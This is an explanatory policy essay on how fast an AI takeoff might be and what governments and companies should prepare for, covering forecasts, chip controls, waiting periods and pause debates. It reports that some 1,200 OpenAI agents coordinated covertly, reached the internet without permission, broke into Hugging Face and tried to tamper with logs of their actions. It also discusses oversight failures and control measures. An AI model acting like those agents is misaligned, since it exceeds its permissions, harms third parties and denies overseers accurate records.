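The forecasters also influence each other. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt all helped with or commented on Cotra's post, and Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when he guessed five months for the doubling time in coding. Mother Jones describes the field as a small world and notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. Experts who talk to each other may correct mistakes sooner, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

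The three methods in the August update are better evidence, because revenue and time horizons measure different things and still gave similar dates. However, the authors had to guess many of the inputs, and the AI Futures Project admits that they may have unconsciously chosen values that fitted what they already believed. The similar dates are also only for when AI will automate coding. The methods don't estimate how fast progress would be after that, and Kokotajlo trusted the model's predictions less on that question.

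Much of the November shift depends on figures from a single company. OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller acceleration and would have given forecasters much less reason to change their dates. Correcting its model moved the same team's central forecasts years later, and one new measurement then moved them most of the way back, all within 20 months. Those revisions show how uncertain the forecasts are better than the agreement among models in any one month does.

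## Why does the answer change what should be done?

Governments and AI companies have to prepare for takeoff before anyone knows how fast it will be, and preparations that suit one speed can be useless or harmful at another. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra traces several disputes to takeoff speed, including whether one country could dominate the rest and whether to slow AI down. In Hyperdimensional, Ball similarly attributes much of the disagreement over how strictly to regulate AI to different intuitions about automated research.

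### Learning from failures

A slow takeoff would let people learn to control powerful AI by seeing how weaker AI goes wrong. The clearest case so far involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to take cybersecurity tests separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

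The damage was small, and people responded fairly quickly. OpenAI disclosed the attack in July 2026. *The AI safety debate* in The Indian Express reports that the company later paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and tightened its controls. Outside investigators published an analysis in August, but they needed AI to get through all the material. In that time, AI made about a month's progress. At ten times today's pace, it would have made about a year's, and the investigators might have been studying a system that OpenAI had already replaced.

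Ord points out that faster self-improvement would make each new release a bigger jump in capability. Society might not see what harm a moderately powerful AI can do before a far more powerful one arrives. A single misaligned AI could also deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. In a fast takeoff, researchers would therefore need ways to check AI's research before AI does most of it, and they don't have those yet. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by other AI systems an unsolved problem, and note that recent models have become harder to oversee.

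But researchers can test their methods only on the AI they have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because studying the risks of the models available then was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

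Smith, writing on Noahpinion, expects a slowdown to provide about as much time but thinks that time would be much less useful. He roughly estimates that halving the pace of progress would delay an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He expects AI to outpace alignment research (work on making AI pursue the aims people intend) as soon as the explosion starts. That is a good reason not to rely on research done during an explosion, but a weaker objection to research finished beforehand.

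AI could speed up safety research too. If safety and capability research both went ten times as fast, each generation of AI would get as much safety work as it does now. However, safety research often lacks a score to improve, which capability research usually has. Even a high score can be misleading, as Anthropic found when Claude's best alignment method didn't carry over to a production model. People would also have only a tenth of the time to check each result.

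If compute limits the pace of AI progress, safety researchers will be short of chips for experiments, like everyone else, and a larger share of the chips will help them more than extra AI labour. Chan and colleagues list compute allocations, tax incentives and prizes as ways governments could support safety research.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers advance at today's pace, with one six months behind the other. The leader then automates its research and goes ten times as fast. After t months, its lead, measured in months of progress at today's pace, is

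6 + 9t

Six months later, when the follower reaches the point where the leader began to accelerate, the lead has grown from six months' worth of progress to five years' worth. If the follower now accelerates in the same way, the lead stays at five years' worth, though the follower is still only six months behind by the calendar.

The lead matters much less under the other views. If a shortage of compute holds the leader to twice today's pace, its lead grows to only one year's worth of progress. If AI stalls near human level, the follower catches up within six months.

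According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimates that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If progress were ten times faster, a 6 to 12 month lead over China would equal 5 to 10 years of progress at today's pace.

Cotra thinks that if a six-month lead in AI became a centuries-long lead in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else. But even one century of progress in six months is 200 times the normal pace, and someone would still have to build the weapons. A decisive lead in hacking needs much less physical work, and Chan and colleagues say a modest military lead could become decisive in cyberspace, for example. They warn that rivals who expected this might threaten or attack first. In a slow takeoff, a rival has less reason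 to attack because it can wait and catch up.

Power could also shift within a country. Chan and colleagues worry that people with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. Once AI runs important parts of the state, anyone trying to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate.

Rivals can narrow these gaps by copying or theft. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace, and the gap would be larger if companies kept their best models for internal use. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Theft would make a decisive lead less likely, but it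 would also give more people control of a dangerous system.

### Laws and takeoffs

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. The EU's AI Act took about three years and three months to go from proposal to law. California's 2025 law on AI transparency took about nine months. The table shows how many such laws a legislature could pass, one after another, during takeoffs of different lengths.

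| View | Illustrative takeoff | Laws at the EU's speed | Laws at California's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow climb | 10 years | 3 | 13 |
| Compute sets the pace | 5 years | 1 | 6 |
| Fast takeoff | 6 months | 0 | 0 |

If AI stalls near human level, lawmakers have as long as they need. In a ten-year takeoff, they can pass a law, see what goes wrong, and amend it. In a six-month takeoff, only laws already in force will help. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that a US law is more likely under the new Democratic Congress, but President Trump could veto it.

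People who expect slow effects, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, favour resilience, which means making society better able to absorb and recover from harm. This doesn't require predicting which dangers AI will bring. Legal liability works similarly, since companies become more careful when courts make them pay for harm. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside new regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough alone. It works best when harms are small enough for the victims, the courts and the company to survive them.

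Early rules can also do damage. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's proposals would give officials a kill switch over AI with no check on their power. He adds that strict rules would let the largest companies shut out competitors. Chan and colleagues see a similar danger and give the example of a government that slows research at every company except one it favours.

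The case for preparing powers in advance is that governments can act very quickly when the law already allows it. Late one Friday afternoon in 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security concerns but didn't define them. Prepared powers would let governments act this quickly in an emergency, but they would also make arbitrary orders easier, so the conditions for using them matter as much as the powers themselves.

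### Visibility, steering and adaptation

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare measures now and activate them as evidence of benefits and risks emerges. Their paper has unusual backing for a proposal to regulate the industry. Its authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, though they signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026). The paper sets three priorities.

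The first is visibility. Companies use their best AI internally before they release it, and existing reporting laws largely don't cover this use. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and what is holding progress back. The reports would also cover who decides to give AI a larger role in research, how people oversee it, and what has gone wrong. Governments could go further and place auditors inside companies, as US nuclear and banking regulators do.

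Governments could also steer AI development. They could make further development conditional on adequate safety measures, or limit how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period. They could arrange with data centre operators to pause particular research jobs in an emergency, and require companies to run some automated research on computers with no outside connection. To reduce the risk of war, countries could share reports of incidents, negotiate agreements and make clear how they would respond if a rival scaled up automated research.

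The third priority is adaptation, or helping society cope if an explosion happens anyway. Governments would write emergency plans for mass job losses or a loss of control, and learn to use AI safely in their own work. They would also pay for defences such as treatments for engineered diseases. To protect checks on power, they could require government AI to follow the law, and could give citizens' groups AI good enough to detect official abuses.

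Amodei has since proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using new models that advance the frontier in this way, with an exception for safety work.

A fixed waiting period slows a fast takeoff much more than a slow one. Suppose each model helps to build the next, and building one takes three months. A 14-day wait makes the cycle about 15% longer, and a 90-day wait roughly doubles it. If AI cut the building time to two weeks, the 90-day wait would make the cycle more than seven times as long. With a 90-day wait, no company could complete more than about four cycles a year. However, the older model can keep doing research during the wait, and the wait doesn't limit how much better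 each new model is. A company could respond by making fewer, larger jumps, which would give people less chance to learn from intermediate systems. A waiting period would therefore work better alongside a limit on the size of each jump.

### Control of chips

Chips are easier to control than ideas, because few companies make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide. If compute determines how fast AI improves, a government that limits chips can lengthen takeoff by years. It can also hold back a rival and use some of the resulting lead to go more slowly itself. Amodei supports this approach, and Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to pass three chip-control bills: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

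These limits weaken if software can improve quickly on existing chips. A ban on new chips wouldn't affect the ones companies already have, which might be enough to run millions of AI researchers. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute would also go out of date. California's 2025 law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then a year later a developer can match a model at that threshold with a third of the compute. If software improved ten times as fast, it would become 3^10, or about 59,000, times as efficient in a year, and a single H100 chip could train an equally good model in about seven weeks. No one knows whether software can improve that much, but a much smaller gain would also make the threshold useless.

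Even then, governments could control how companies use their chips. An order to stop automated research in a few large data centres would slow a software explosion, provided inspectors could tell research from ordinary customer use. The evidence on experiment compute is too mixed to show whether limiting the supply of chips would be enough without such inspections.

The effect of a pause also depends on what it covers. A two-year pause on AI development alone would add to the compute overhang and could make the eventual takeoff faster. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would restart with more than six times as many. A pause that also limited chip production would largely avoid this problem but would cost the industry much more.

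### Who wants to slow down

Anthropic moved in stages towards calling for a slowdown. In June 2026, it said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down immediately. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development and thought that agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage if they were more capable. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside companies, then agreeing on limits among democracies, and finally seeking an agreement that includes China.

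*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still opposes a full pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and Amodei believes people can build AI safely. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over a US competitor, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. A company that delayed this long during a fast takeoff would lose much more of its lead. A competitor advancing at ten times today's pace would make about 14 months' worth of progress, at today's rate, in those six weeks. Companies therefore have more reason to agree on a slowdown before progress accelerates.

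Others want to go further. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies aren't on track to align a SAR, and that a misaligned one would build its own successors. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The AI researcher David Krueger told The Indian Express that the world needs an immediate and indefinite moratorium. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence.

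The most prominent opponent in the industry is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips involved. He told AI companies to "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Antena 3's *Război între Anthropic și Nvidia pe tema AI* reports that he also sees no need for new regulation and says companies should simply wait to release products until they are sure the products are safe. Waiting might protect customers, but AI can also do harm before it is released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and in a fast takeoff the most dangerous systems might exist for months before any release.

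Trump has called fears of AI taking over a hoax and says a slowdown would help only China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump also said "whoever wins AI wins". That claim fits poorly with dismissing the danger, because a small lead is most likely to be decisive in a fast takeoff, which is also when people are most likely to lose control. China hasn't welcomed a slowdown either. According to Alberto, President Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

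Some critics think it is premature to prepare for an intelligence explosion. The Internet Governance Project's *anthropic tries to revive the ai pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. Other critics point to Anthropic's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. An Economist article in Mint notes that any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up, though it finds Anthropic's leaders sincere. Anthropic's interests are a good reason for someone else to set the limits, but they don't show that its forecast is wrong.

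### The cost of being wrong

If governments expect a slow takeoff and get a fast one, they will have no suitable law, no tested way to control the AI and little time to develop either. The result could be permanent. If they expect a fast takeoff and get a slow one, they may delay valuable technology, strengthen the largest companies and give officials powers that are hard to take back. Fewer people may also believe the next warning.

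Delaying AI can mean that more people die. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Around 60 million people die each year, and if AI could eventually prevent even 1% of those deaths, reaching that point a year later would mean about 600,000 more deaths. The number might be lower, because new treatments would still have to go through clinical trials and a pause could exempt medical uses of existing AI.

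One simple way to compare the two mistakes is to let p be the chance of an explosion, H the harm it would do if no one slowed down, e the share of that harm a pause would prevent, and C the cost of the pause. The pause is worthwhile if

p × e × H > C

People can agree on how likely an intelligence explosion is and still disagree about whether to pause, because they disagree about how much harm a pause would prevent. Suppose an explosion would do 100 times as much harm as pausing. If a pause would prevent all the harm from an explosion, even a 2% chance of one justifies pausing. If it would prevent only a tenth, the chance has to be above 10%. Sceptics think the chance of an explosion is tiny. Smith thinks a pause would prevent almost none of the harm, because an explosion would come anyway and no one could make it safe. If the US paused alone and a less careful developer took the lead, pausing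 could even increase the harm.

In the formula, a pause is also a single decision, but governments can start with milder measures and go further if the evidence gets worse. This reduces the harm from being wrong in either direction, as long as they can act fast enough when they need to.

### What makes sense at any speed

Mowshowitz thinks a good plan has to work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or much later. Reporting requirements meet this standard. They are a small burden compared with a pause, governments could use them to see whether progress is accelerating, and they would still help regulators if AI stalled. Evaluators inside companies could check the reports. Six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, with privileges similar to employees', and OpenAI has promised evaluators similar access.

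Better security is also useful whichever view is right. Anthropic has found more than 18,000 problems in its own systems, according to Punto Informatico. Fixing them would make its models harder to steal, whether they are slightly or vastly better than a rival's. Other organisations also need stronger defences, even if AI never improves again. Anthropic says an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within weeks, faster than people could fix them. Defenders would have time to catch up if progress stalled, but in a fast takeoff, much more capable attackers could exploit any flaws that remained.

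Emergency plans, practice exercises and direct communication between rivals also require few resources. The White House opposes a slowdown but has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

A waiting period is also a reasonable bet if it has little effect on slow development. A 90-day wait would be a heavy burden if takeoff turned out to be slow, but Anthropic's 14 days would be a much lighter one. A law could let regulators extend the wait if companies' reports showed that the time between model generations was shrinking fast.

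Governments could also start work now on ways to verify that a rival is keeping an agreement. Inspectors would need to measure how data centres use their chips without learning the owner's secrets. This research may produce little more than better monitoring of data centres if takeoff is slow, but if takeoff is fast, countries that want to pause together will need those methods immediately and may have no time to develop them.
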